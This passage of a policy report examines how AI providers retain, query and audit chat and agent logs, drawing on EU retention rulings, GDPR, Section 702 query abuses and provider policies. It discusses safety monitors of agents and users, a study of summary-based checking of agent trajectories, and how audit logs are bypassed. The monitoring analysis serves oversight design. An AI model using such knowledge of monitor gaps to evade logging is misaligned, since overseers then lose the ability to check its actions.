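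Several governments kept similar national laws. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court ruled that they could not require general retention to fight crime, but could require targeted retention. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it added exceptions, including one for national security. These cases and later rulings set the following rules.

| What a state wants companies to keep | Purpose | Position under EU law |
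|---|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | Fighting crime, including serious crime | Barred |
| Everyone's traffic and location data | Meeting a genuine, serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable | Allowed for a limited, renewable period, subject to review by a court or independent body |
| Traffic and location data about particular groups or places | Fighting serious crime | Allowed for a limited period, if objective evidence supports the choice |
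| Data that companies already hold about particular users | Investigating serious crime | Allowed for a short period, subject to review by a court |
| Everyone's internet addresses | Fighting serious crime, or lesser crime under strict storage conditions | Allowed for a limited period |

Governments have tried to widen the exceptions. In a 2022 case that arose from an Irish murder conviction, the Court refused to treat even murder as a threat to national security. Germany had cut its retention period to ten weeks, and to four weeks for location data, but in *SpaceNet*, decided the same year, the Court still found the law too broad because even a short record of everyone's contacts and movements can support precise conclusions about their lives. This reasoning resembles Kagan's refusal in *Chatrie* to give the police a grace period.

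The last row of the table comes partly from a 2024 ruling on French measures against online copyright infringement. The Court allowed general retention of internet addresses even for minor offences, if companies store them separately enough from other data that nobody can use them to build a picture of someone's life. The length of time the state may require companies to keep records therefore depends partly on how easily someone can combine them.

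A law that made AI companies keep every chat for the police would be harder to defend than any of these laws. When the Court of Justice struck down the EU directive in 2014, it acknowledged that the directive did not cover what people had said. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to privacy in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), which concerned a law that made messaging services keep the contents of all messages for six months.

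These rulings limit states, even when companies store the data. If Germany ordered OpenAI to keep all chats for ten weeks in case the police needed them, *SpaceNet* would be a strong argument against the order, but it does not apply if OpenAI keeps the same chats for its own purposes. The distinction makes sense to the extent that users can choose another provider and a company can't imprison them. It makes less sense if every major provider keeps chats and the police can obtain them, because the result is much the same database that the Court would not let a government require.

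### What European law asks of companies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies, including American ones that offer services to people in the EU. Under its *storage limitation* rule, a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. The rule doesn't set a number of days, so the company must justify its own period and tell people what it is or how it decides.

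Two rulings show how courts apply this. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that Digi could copy customers' data to test and repair its systems if that use was compatible with why it had collected the data, but could not keep the copy once it had finished. In 2023 the Court held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, could not keep records of people's release from their debts longer than the public register it took them from. The register deleted the records after six months, while SCHUFA kept them for three years. Their usefulness to lenders did not justify keeping them longer, and an AI company could not rely on usefulness alone either.

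The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school, to record events automatically. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

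An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk under the Act, and a clinic's booking agent probably isn't either, though a system that ranks emergency patients would be. Even for high-risk systems, the Act requires records of events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works, but generally not every word of every conversation. A hiring tool's operator might meet this requirement by recording when the tool ran, which version it used and how it scored each applicant. The GDPR would give the operator a reason to store no more than that.

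### What the providers keep

How long the main providers keep records depends on the product and on whether a monitor has flagged the conversation. The table's figures for Google and the ChatGPT app date from 2025.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for software developers | 30 days | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 years for the monitor's scores |
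| OpenAI, for software developers | Up to 30 days | Longer where the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| ChatGPT app | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer for safety or legal reasons |
| Google's Gemini, for software developers | 55 days | No separate period |
| Gemini app | 18 months unless the user changes the setting, or up to 72 hours with history off | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed them |

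The Anthropic row comes from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, and the period for OpenAI's developers comes from OpenAI's *Your data*. Some agent records are kept much longer than the periods in those documents. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, transcripts of agent sessions on users' own machines are available to business customers through its compliance service and are kept for six years unless the customer sets another period. A company may want such records to investigate its staff, but they would include the sister's email if an employee ran the errand at work.

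Under the GDPR's test, 30 days seems fairly easy to justify if the purpose is to catch attacks that unfold over several weeks. Two years for flagged conversations is plausible, because banned users come back and investigations take time. Seven years for scores is the hardest to defend, because a flag from the monitor is enough to start that period, and most first-stage flags are wrong when misuse is rare. The scores may therefore be mostly about people who did nothing wrong, and the conversations that could clear them are deleted five years before the scores are.

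### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Many business customers had arranged *zero data retention*, meaning that the provider stores no prompts or outputs once it has answered a request. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and began keeping all their prompts and outputs for 30 days, because it said some misuse shows up only across many requests. Consumers saw no change, since Anthropic already stored their chats. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the 30 days as a minimum. By November the rule covered six models.

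Customers objected to the data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them because storing the data would break privacy rules, including the GDPR. That overstates the GDPR's limits, because it allows storage that a company can justify. But the requirement still created practical problems. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses have to notify their own customers and change contracts when they let another company hold their data, and many work under rules about who may see legal advice or drug-safety reports.

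The rule also discouraged some outside testing. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and that it could lose business if competitors did not follow.

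Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was testing a way to look for patterns of misuse while keeping zero data retention. At the start of September, Anthropic announced that business customers would be able to store the records in their own cloud accounts, where automated systems would scan them. Until that was ready, eligible customers could use the models with zero data retention. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change for enterprise customers on 23 November, and two days later *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described the system as a public beta.

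Anthropic no longer holds these customers' records, but the records still exist, and it's unclear for how long. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* says that customers must still keep them for 30 days, while The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* says that customers set their own periods. The change solves most of the problem for a bank worried about its secrets. For the sister, it means that her sibling's employer holds a copy of her email instead of an AI company, which she might well like less. Businesses outside the new arrangements still face the 30-day rule.

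OpenAI's alternative also has exceptions. *Our commitment to zero data retention* says the company keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse, even for zero-retention customers. OpenAI also reserves the right, after written notice, to end zero retention for particular customers on certain models when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and review the conversations its classifiers flag.

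This resembles the targeted retention that the Court of Justice allows, while Anthropic's original rule was closer to general retention. Targeting spares most customers, but it works only if the company already has a reason to suspect someone, and an attacker who sees the notice may leave. OpenAI is also less selective with everyone else, keeping ordinary developers' prompts for up to 30 days by default. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that the new system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

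### The New York Times orders

The copyright litigation against OpenAI shows that a lawsuit can override a company's deletion policy. The New York Times and other publishers allege that OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission, and they wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had erased. One user who tried to intervene called this mass surveillance, but Judge Wang rejected the comparison because the order only required a company to keep documents for a lawsuit.

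The judge was right that nobody was watching the users, but those who had pressed "delete" had reason to expect their chats to disappear within 30 days. OpenAI now had to keep those chats indefinitely because of a dispute that did not involve the users. The duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025, though the data OpenAI had already saved under the order remained available for the case. Zero-retention customers were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their conversations.

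In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million consumer chats. OpenAI objected that at least 99.99% of them were irrelevant. Wang thought the privacy risk acceptable because OpenAI had removed identifying details and a court order restricted what the lawyers could do with the chats. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026. Chats that don't reproduce any articles can still be relevant because they may support OpenAI's argument that its use of the articles was fair.

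Patterson Law Firm's *When 'Anonymous' Isn't Enough* (2025) objects that people can often be identified from such data and that the users had no chance to be heard. The first objection is fair, because reporters easily traced Thelma Arnold from her AOL searches. Still, lawyers who face penalties for misusing the chats are much less likely to try to identify anyone than strangers who download a public file. The second objection is harder to answer, because OpenAI had its own reasons to resist and users could not be sure it would argue for their interests.

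The sample came from chats between December 2022 and November 2024, before the preservation order. OpenAI had them largely because it keeps consumer chats until users delete them. Its ordinary retention policy therefore exposed more people to this demand than the preservation order did.

A court may still be able to order the disclosure of logs stored with customers. American courts can make a party produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and a company can control a document that someone else stores. An AI company could argue that it does not control a bank's records if its contract only lets it scan them, but that argument is much weaker if it can demand copies. The publishers could also ask the bank for the records directly.

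### The case for keeping the raw record

A safety team can delete raw logs and keep summaries, but the strongest argument against doing so is that the team can't know in advance what it will need to check. Suppose a company learns that its agents have been revealing users' medical appointments in emails. An existing summary might record that an agent booked a clinic appointment and replied to the user's sister. It might not record whether the reply mentioned the clinic, because whoever designed the summary had no reason to include that detail.

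People wrongly flagged by a monitor may also need the raw record. If a user's description of a poisoning is flagged, for example, an earlier conversation outlining the plot of a novel could show why they wrote it. If the company keeps flagged chats for two years and deletes everything else after 30 days, it may delete evidence in the user's favour while keeping the flagged chat. Livingston and Lynch made the same point about defendants who need a complete copy of a hard drive.

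In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested how much information a summary loses. One model wrote a factual account of what the agent did in each of 900 trajectories, without being given the questions that would be asked later. A second model used only that account to check rules such as "do not email anyone the user did not mention". The researchers compared its results with those it produced from the full trajectory. They scored both using AUC, the chance that the checker ranks a trajectory that broke the rule above one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

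The model was significantly more accurate with the summary than with the full record on four of the eight sets of rules, with no significant difference on the others. On the rule about unmentioned recipients, it scored 0.84 with the summary and 0.59 with the full record, perhaps because small models lose track of details in long texts. Checking eight rules with the summary also took about a fifth as much processing. But a larger model reading the full record did better on some sets, including one that required adding up amounts across several actions. The summaries also failed on long outputs from agents that operate a computer, and on rules about what messages said.

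That last failure would matter in the March example, where the question is what the agent wrote to the sister. The choice is difficult because the contents of messages are also what a privacy-minded company would most like to delete. Even a summary would reveal that the user booked an appointment at a particular clinic, because it has to record recipients, amounts and files to be useful.

The best argument against keeping raw logs is that they become less useful over time while the risk of exposure keeps growing. A company can keep the full record while an attack might still be unfolding, then keep only a summary, except for conversations that are under investigation or that a user asks it to save. This would lose some evidence. In Tumbler Ridge, eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, although those conversations had already been flagged and the exception would have covered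 them.

Providers could work out how much evidence they would lose by deleting records sooner, because they know when they confirmed each case of misuse and how old the decisive records were by then. Keeping everyone's conversations for more than 30 days would be hard to justify if nearly all of those records were newer than that, but the case would be much stronger if many were six months old. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives these figures in its retention policies.

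## Who may look, and for what purpose

A company that keeps every conversation for 30 days must still decide which of its staff may open them, and why. Looking something up in records already held is called a *query*. A query adds no conversations to the log, but an employee who searches for a woman's name may see an email about her marriage. Courts disagree about whether the government needs a separate justification to query records it collected lawfully.

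The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026), which coordinates American intelligence agencies, describes a query as a basic step in reviewing data the government already has, and stresses that querying collects no new data. A query can also help an innocent person. If a woman shares a name and some travel habits with a terrorist, a search may show that they are different people and end the investigation of her.

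Police can usually look again at evidence they lawfully hold, but they sometimes need a warrant for the first look. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that officers generally need a warrant to search a phone they take during an arrest. A database of intercepted emails is more like that phone than a case file officers have already read. Penn CERL, a research centre on ethics and the rule of law, points out that nobody knows what a particular message contains, or who wrote it, until a query retrieves it.

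### The NSA's telephone records

From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, let the National Security Agency collect records of nearly every call handled by certain American phone companies. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The court accepted such broad collection largely because its orders restricted what analysts could look up.

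An NSA analyst could start a search only from a phone number that met the test of *reasonable, articulable suspicion*, meaning specific facts linked it to a listed terrorist group. Just under 300 numbers met this test in 2012. The analyst could then move up to three "hops" away, to the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. The NSA kept the records for five years.

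The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, showed how many phone numbers three hops can reach. If every number has 75 new contacts, the first hop reaches 75 numbers, the second another 5,625 and the third another 421,875. Analysts who started with 300 numbers a year could therefore collect the records of more than 120 million numbers. The NSA put the results in a separate database, which analysts could search without meeting the suspicion test again.

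When a safety team investigates accounts linked to a banned user, the number of people it reaches depends on the kind of link. A shared payment card usually leads to one or two other people, but a shared internet address at a university could lead to thousands in a single step. A rule that limits how many steps the team may take from the banned user's account should therefore also limit which kinds of link it may follow.

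The NSA failed to apply the suspicion test properly for more than two years before the court found out. Every day the agency compared incoming call records with an alert list, and in January 2009 only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on that list had passed the test. The agency said its staff thought the rule covered only records already in its archive. Judge Reggie Walton found this implausible and wrote that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively". For about six months he generally required the NSA to get court approval for each number before querying it.

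The programme also achieved little. In 2014 the oversight board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. President Obama cut the limit to two hops that year. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorised the programme, and Congress replaced it with a system in which phone companies kept the records and searched them for numbers the surveillance court had approved. That system still produced about 534 million records from 40 targets in 2017, counting duplicates. In 2018 the NSA began deleting all the records it had received under that system, because some companies had sent records it had no right to hold. The legal authority for the system lapsed in 2020.

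### Hasbajrami and searches for Americans

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, letting intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated that there were about 350,000 targets in 2025. The agencies may not target Americans, but they do collect the messages of Americans who write to a target, and staff can then search for those Americans by name, phone number or email address.

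The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) recounts the main court challenge. In September 2011 agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent U.S. resident, as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The government told him only after his sentencing that some of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. The trial judge let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence, so he pleaded guilty again and appealed.

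The Second Circuit held in 2019 that the government had lawfully collected a defendant's emails with foreign targets, and it treated any later query for his name as a separate event that also had to be reasonable. An agency that looks through its own case files is doing ordinary police work. But if agents search a vast intelligence database for a known American, with no reason to think the person has done anything wrong or even appears in it, the search starts to resemble a general warrant. The judges didn't know which queries the FBI had run, so they sent the case back to the lower court.

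In a ruling published in early 2025, the trial court decided that such queries generally require a warrant. The government relied on an exception for foreign intelligence, but the judge rejected that argument because agents had run the queries over many months, with no emergency, and the government had not explained how getting a warrant would have delayed them. Hasbajrami still lost, because the agents had followed court-approved rules in 2011 and the judge therefore admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception.

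This is the only court to have required a warrant, as Lawfare emphasises. In 2024, the FISC held that the existing procedures satisfied the Fourth Amendment without one. ACLU (2026) reported that the Second Circuit heard a new appeal on 28 April, but that court apparently hasn't ruled yet.

*Chatrie* should help Hasbajrami. The Second Circuit cited *Carpenter* only once in its 2019 decision, as Machtiger (2021) noted. Justice Kagan has since objected to letting police pick, after the fact, two hours from a complete record of someone's movements, and the same objection applies to picking one person out of years of stored email. The government can answer that police had to obtain Chatrie's data from Google, whereas the FBI already has the emails. But that answer works only if lawful collection also justifies every later search, which the Second Circuit has denied.

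A more practical objection is that intelligence officers often run a query to find out whether there is anything to suspect, at a point when they could not yet show probable cause. Safety teams often search for the same reason. The objection is weaker when suspicion already exists. In 2025 more than half of the terms the FBI used to search for Americans concerned people it was already investigating.

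The objection also justifies lowering the standard, but not removing it. Under the Section 702 rules, a query must be designed to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts suggesting that it will, and avoid retrieving other material unnecessarily. An AI company could adapt these rules fairly easily. An employee who wanted to search for the sister would have to write down what danger they were looking for, which facts suggested that her messages would reveal it, and why narrower search terms wouldn't work.

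### What the FBI's compliance figures leave out

The FBI had such a standard for years and often broke it. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) lists improper searches for people arrested during the 2020 protests, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023), from the digital-rights group CDT, reports over 8,000 improper FBI queries in 2022. POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules* describes NSA queries using terms that the agency's lawyers had not approved.

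Some FBI staff misunderstood the standard, and the software made things worse. It searched Section 702 data unless the user opted out, so people sometimes searched it without realising. It also let them run thousands of names in one batch, so one mistake could be repeated thousands of times. When they had to give a reason for looking at the results, they could pick one from a menu.

Starting in 2021, the FBI changed its software as well as its training. Staff now have to opt in to searching Section 702 data, type out the facts that justify a search for an American, and enter the name of the lawyer who approved it. In 2024 Congress wrote most of these changes into law and required the Justice Department to audit every search for an American.

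*FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* shows that the FBI's recorded searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Those totals count each search term once, however often staff used it. In the year after the 2024 law, Justice Department lawyers reviewed about 9,089 individual queries and judged 127 (1.4%) improper. About half of the 127 met the standard for a query but broke another rule, such as the one requiring prior approval.

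However, these figures cover only the queries that the FBI recorded. Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) explains that in August 2024 the Justice Department learned of a "filtering" tool that let FBI staff search the data without recording a reason, getting approval or leaving a record to audit. The department reported that the tool was switched off in early 2025. Goitein (2026) told Congress that nobody knows how many times staff used the tool to search for Americans, or how many of those searches were improper.

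The FBI's several layers of oversight did not solve this problem, because they relied on much the same logs. The Justice Department's lawyers have no independent access to the FBI's search systems and start from logs that the FBI sends them. The FBI's internal auditors draw on the same systems. The Inspector General's staff relied on the lawyers' findings instead of assessing individual queries themselves.

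Staff did not apply the rules for queries to the NSA's alert list or the FBI's filter because they did not treat either tool as a query. An AI company could easily make the same mistake, for example by requiring approval to search for a user by name but letting engineers sort conversations by topic on a dashboard, or ask a model what a group of users has been discussing, without it. The approval requirement should cover any tool that selects people's records for someone to see.

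Internal rules helped once the FBI built them into its software and outsiders checked the results. But witnesses told the Inspector General's staff that some agents now avoid useful searches because they fear punishment for honest mistakes or think the searches aren't worth the trouble. If an AI company made every search an ordeal, its staff might do the same and miss an attack. It would do better to respond to a mistyped name with training and reserve dismissal for deliberate misuse, such as looking up a former partner.

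Section 702's future is uncertain. The law lapsed automatically on 12 June, but surveillance can continue under existing court orders until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that the orders expire on 17 March 2027 and that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. In a letter to colleagues, he wrote that a still-secret FISC opinion from March describes "serious abuses" (Wyden, 2026). According to press reports summarised by the Brennan Center, the court found that the FBI was using another filtering tool and that the NSA and CIA had similar ones.

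### The baseball players' drug tests

A query rule controls how someone searches for records, but not what they do with other things they see along the way. The Ninth Circuit faced this problem in *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing* (2010).

In 2002 the Major League Baseball players' union agreed to drug tests for the following year, on the understanding that the results would stay anonymous. Federal agents investigating a steroid supplier obtained a warrant for the results of ten players they had grounds to suspect. At the testing company, the agents copied a computer directory that also held results for hundreds of other players. The warrant called for computer specialists to separate the ten players' records from the rest, but the lead investigator looked through the directory himself and used what he found to seek more warrants.

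The government relied on the *plain view* rule, which lets officers who are lawfully searching a place seize evidence of other crimes they see there. The rule makes sense in a physical search, where officers looking for a stolen television can't open spice jars. On a computer, though, officers may have to open every file to find the right one, which puts everything in plain view. The Ninth Circuit refused to let the agents benefit from ignoring the separation procedure, and largely upheld orders to return the records.

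The court's first version of the decision, in 2009, set out rules for future computer searches. Under these rules, judges should insist that the government agree not to rely on the plain view doctrine. Specialists or an independent third party should separate the relevant data and keep the rest from investigators, and the government should then return or destroy what it had no right to keep. In 2010 the court moved the rules into a concurring opinion by five judges, so they are advice and not binding law.

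People who separate material this way are often called a *filter team*, and their independence depends on their employer. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit faulted prosecutors for using a filter team to sort a law firm's emails, partly because it let government staff decide questions of legal privilege that a judge should have decided.

A safety team could use the same arrangement. One reviewer would open the flagged conversation, copy out the turns relevant to the suspected danger, and pass only those to whoever decides whether to ban the user or report them to police. That person would learn of the husband's threat but not the clinic appointment. But context can change what a threat means, so the decision-maker needs a way to request more of the conversation, with each request recorded.

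The baseball case also shows why supporters of monitoring should care about how its data is reused. The players had accepted the tests because they were promised anonymity, and some of their names later leaked to the press. The Ninth Circuit worried that players would not agree to such tests again. Businesses that accept logging on the promise that it is only for safety could reasonably refuse further logging if they learned that the logs had been used for something else.

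### Reusing a safety log

*Purpose limitation* is the rule that limits a company's use of data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. Under the GDPR, a company must specify its purposes when it collects data, and any later use must be compatible with them unless the person consents or a suitable law permits it. To judge compatibility, the company considers how closely the purposes are connected, what people would expect, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people and what safeguards exist.

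The United States has no general rule of this kind, but the Federal Trade Commission can act when a company breaks its promises. Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, and more than 140 million people supplied them. The company then used them to target advertisements, for which it paid $150 million in 2022.

A company can try to escape purpose limitation by listing every possible use in its privacy policy. A better test for a safety log is whether the company would keep the record without a safety reason. If it wouldn't, as with a chat the user has deleted or a record held only under Anthropic's 30-day rule, any other use takes advantage of an exception that the user accepted, or had to accept, for safety.

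*Training* is the least clear case. Using flagged conversations to improve the monitor that flagged them serves the original purpose and may spare other people from false alarms, but using them to make a chatbot more fluent doesn't serve that purpose. Either way, a model can memorise parts of its training data, so some of the conversation may remain in the model after the company deletes the log. In a related case in 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos, as well as photos it should already have deleted.

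*Advertising* is the easiest purpose to rule out. Some advertisers would value a label such as "possible self-harm" for reasons no user would welcome. In a 2024 case brought by the campaigner Max Schrems, the Court of Justice held that Meta could not target advertising using all the personal data it had gathered, without limits on time or type of data. It is also simple to keep safety labels out of the advertising system, since the safety and advertising systems do not depend on each other.

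Whether a company may use agent logs for *employee discipline* depends on what the employee did. Suppose a reviewer checking a coding agent's suspicious deletion sees that an engineer asked the agent to improve a job application. The company should not use that against the engineer. It may discipline the engineer for telling the agent to disable the monitor, because that use falls within the log's purpose.

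European courts have set similar limits. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had recorded a man's intimate messages to his brother and fiancée, then dismissed him for using a work messaging account privately. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether he was told of the monitoring in advance or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the dismissal of a Lithuanian prosecutor for leaking information about a case. It held that authorities could not investigate misconduct at work using phone data retained to fight serious crime.

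A company's own rules about searching its safety logs do not bind a judge in a copyright case. The company could reasonably decide that the logs' purpose does not include finding users who had copied newspaper articles, and forbid its staff to search for them. A court could still order it to hand over the data, as happened when OpenAI had to produce 20 million chats. Deleting data before such an order protects users better than any promise about how the company will use it.

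Ordinary crime raises the plain view problem. A reviewer who opens a conversation because a monitor flagged a possible bomb plot may find that the user grows cannabis or lied on a benefits form. The Stored Communications Act's exception for accidental discoveries might allow the company to tell the police. But if companies routinely did so, a system justified by the need to prevent rare disasters would become a general search for petty offences.

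Congress faced the same choice with data collected under Section 702. Since 2024 it has barred the FBI from searching that data solely for evidence of crime, except to help prevent death or serious injury or to meet legal duties in court cases. The FBI ran 1,081 searches under these exceptions in the year to November 2025, all to find material it might have to disclose to defendants. A similar rule would suit safety logs. Reviewers could report a threat to someone's life even if they found it by chance, but they would not report the cannabis.

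### What Anthropic promises, and who can check

Anthropic describes its access controls in the notice to business customers whose prompts it began keeping for 30 days. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can do so, and only through a controlled route, "for example" after an automated system flags possible harm. The wording allows for other reasons, which the notice doesn't list. A log records each access, and reviewers cannot alter it. Eligible organisations can also hold their own encryption keys and receive records of access to their data.

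| Control | What it guards against | Who outside the company can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read only through a controlled route, such as after a flag | Casual browsing | Customers with access records, for their own data |
| Few approved reviewers | Wide exposure inside the company | An auditor who can see staff permissions |
| Log that reviewers cannot alter | A reviewer hiding a visit | Customers can see entries about themselves, but not whether any are missing |
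| Keys that the customer holds | Continued access after the customer withdraws the key | The customer |
| Automatic deletion after 30 days | Old records piling up | An auditor who can inspect storage and backups |

These controls are sensible, and most would have helped the FBI, but its experience also shows where they could fail. Even if reviewers cannot alter the log, it will miss anyone who reaches the data by a route that doesn't write to it. The promise that the log can't be altered also refers to reviewers, and it is less clear whether an administrator or executive could change it.

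A ban on exporting conversations also matters. If a reviewer copies the sister's email into a spreadsheet, the access log shows one visit, even if fifty people later read the spreadsheet. The company can make copying harder by showing conversations only inside a review tool, but someone could still photograph the screen.

People whose conversations are the most personal have the least power to check who has read them. A bank can negotiate for access records and refuse to sign a contract without them. A person using a chatbot at home generally has to take the company's word for it, and a sister they mention in a conversation may not have an account at all. Companies could cheaply narrow this gap by showing each user when a person opened their conversations and for what general reason, with a delay if an investigation requires one.

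### Regulators and auditors

If users can't check these controls, a regulator might do it for them, but the regulator's access needs limits too. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city rule that made hotels record details about their guests, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. A hotelier who refused could face six months in jail. The Supreme Court struck down the rule 5–4 because it gave hoteliers no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they were punished for refusing it.

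Under this modest remedy, an officer could issue a written demand for the register without probable cause, and the hotelier could comply or ask a judge to review it. If the officer feared tampering, he could guard the register in the meantime. A regulator that wants an AI company's access logs could follow the same procedure without much delay.

The Court has excused the government from ordinary warrant rules in closely regulated industries, but in *Patel* it counted only four: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. The majority also warned against expanding this exception. A government might argue that frontier AI is dangerous enough to qualify, but new duties to publish safety plans are much less extensive than the detailed regulation of gun dealers.

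*Patel* gave hoteliers a right to object but did not decide whether their guests had one, so it may not protect an AI company's users. A company that wants to please its regulator may hand over users' conversations without complaint. *Chatrie* helps users more because it treats some records held by a company as the users' own. A regulator that wants the conversations themselves should therefore have to justify that demand separately from its demand for the company's own paperwork.

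An auditor can usually find out whether staff obey the access rules without reading the logged activity itself. The auditor needs the query log, the written reasons for access, the approvals and the list of people with permission to look. The auditor also needs a list of every tool that can reach the data, compiled from the storage system and not from the company's description of it. The Justice Department lacked such a list when it audited the FBI.

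An auditor can then test the log. The company invents a user and some conversations, someone opens them through each tool, and the auditor checks that the log recorded every visit. If a visit is missing, the auditor has found the equivalent of the FBI's filter without reading a real person's messages.

Checking whether the monitor flags the right people is harder, because nobody can judge a flag without reading the flagged conversation. The auditor could read a random sample of these conversations at the company's offices, with names removed and no copies allowed. If most flags are wrong, this would mostly expose innocent people, so the sample should be no larger than is needed to estimate the error rate.

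Auditors also need protection from the organisation they audit. The FBI set up an internal audit office in 2020 after years of violations. The office was persistently understaffed, and in 2025 the FBI told employees that it would merge the office into another division and eliminate its senior post. A company could do the same to a safety auditor more quietly, which is a reason to have an outsider appoint the auditor.

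### Notice and redress for people wrongly flagged

Hasbajrami could not challenge the queries about him until the government admitted to them, and by then he was in prison. If a reviewer opens a user's conversation and takes no action, the user will normally never hear about it. If the company suspends the account, the user may learn that they broke a rule but not which words caused the problem.

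American credit law offers a practical model. A lender that refuses someone a loan because of a credit report must tell them so and name the agency that supplied it. The person can then see the file and dispute mistakes, which the agency generally has to investigate within 30 days. A user who loses an account over a draft thriller would similarly benefit from notice of the decision, access to the passage that caused it, and a review by a person who reads the rest of the draft.

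People in Europe already have some of these rights. The GDPR lets them request their data and correct errors, and it restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In a second 2023 case about SCHUFA, the German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A monitor's risk score could fall under the same rule if it leads almost automatically to a ban, at least when losing the account seriously harms the user, for example someone who needs it for work.

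The main argument against notice is that it warns attackers. Telling a user which phrase triggered the monitor would help an attacker try again. This risk justifies delayed or vague notice in some cases, but the company can still have a person reconsider the decision without revealing how the monitor works. The United States takes this approach to surveillance complaints from people in certain foreign countries. A review body can order a remedy, but the complainant gets the same standard answer whether or not the body found a violation.

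Notifying users of every flag would be excessive, since a first monitor that is cheap to run may wrongly flag thousands of people whose conversations nobody reads. It makes more sense to notify users after a person has read their conversation or the company has acted on the flag. In the earlier example with two monitors, this would mean contacting about 100 innocent users instead of 10,000.

When an appeal succeeds, the company should also delete the risk score or attach a correction to it, and send the correction to anyone who received the original report, including the police. If it restores the account but keeps the uncorrected score for seven years, a later monitor may treat the old mistake as evidence.

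This scheme still leaves out the sister. The company may have no safe way to contact her, and a message about a flagged email would reveal that her sibling had let an AI agent read it. The GDPR generally requires companies to inform people whose data they obtained from someone else, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The company can still protect her by having the reviewer delete any quotation from her email if the case closes without a finding.

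## Checking activity without keeping or reading it

If no reviewer had read the sister's email, the company would have no quotation from it to delete. Several systems now try to find misuse without giving staff a log they can read. Some show staff only summaries of what large groups of users do, while others let a program read individual conversations that the AI company's employees cannot see.

### Clio and its minimum group sizes

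In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that shows its staff how people use Claude without showing them the conversations. It processes a large batch of conversations (a million in one of Anthropic's studies) in four steps.

1. **Extract.** A model reads each conversation and writes short answers to set questions, such as what the user wanted, leaving out names and other identifying details. The user's question about fasting becomes "asks how to prepare for a blood test".
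2. **Cluster.** A program turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and then groups the neighbours.
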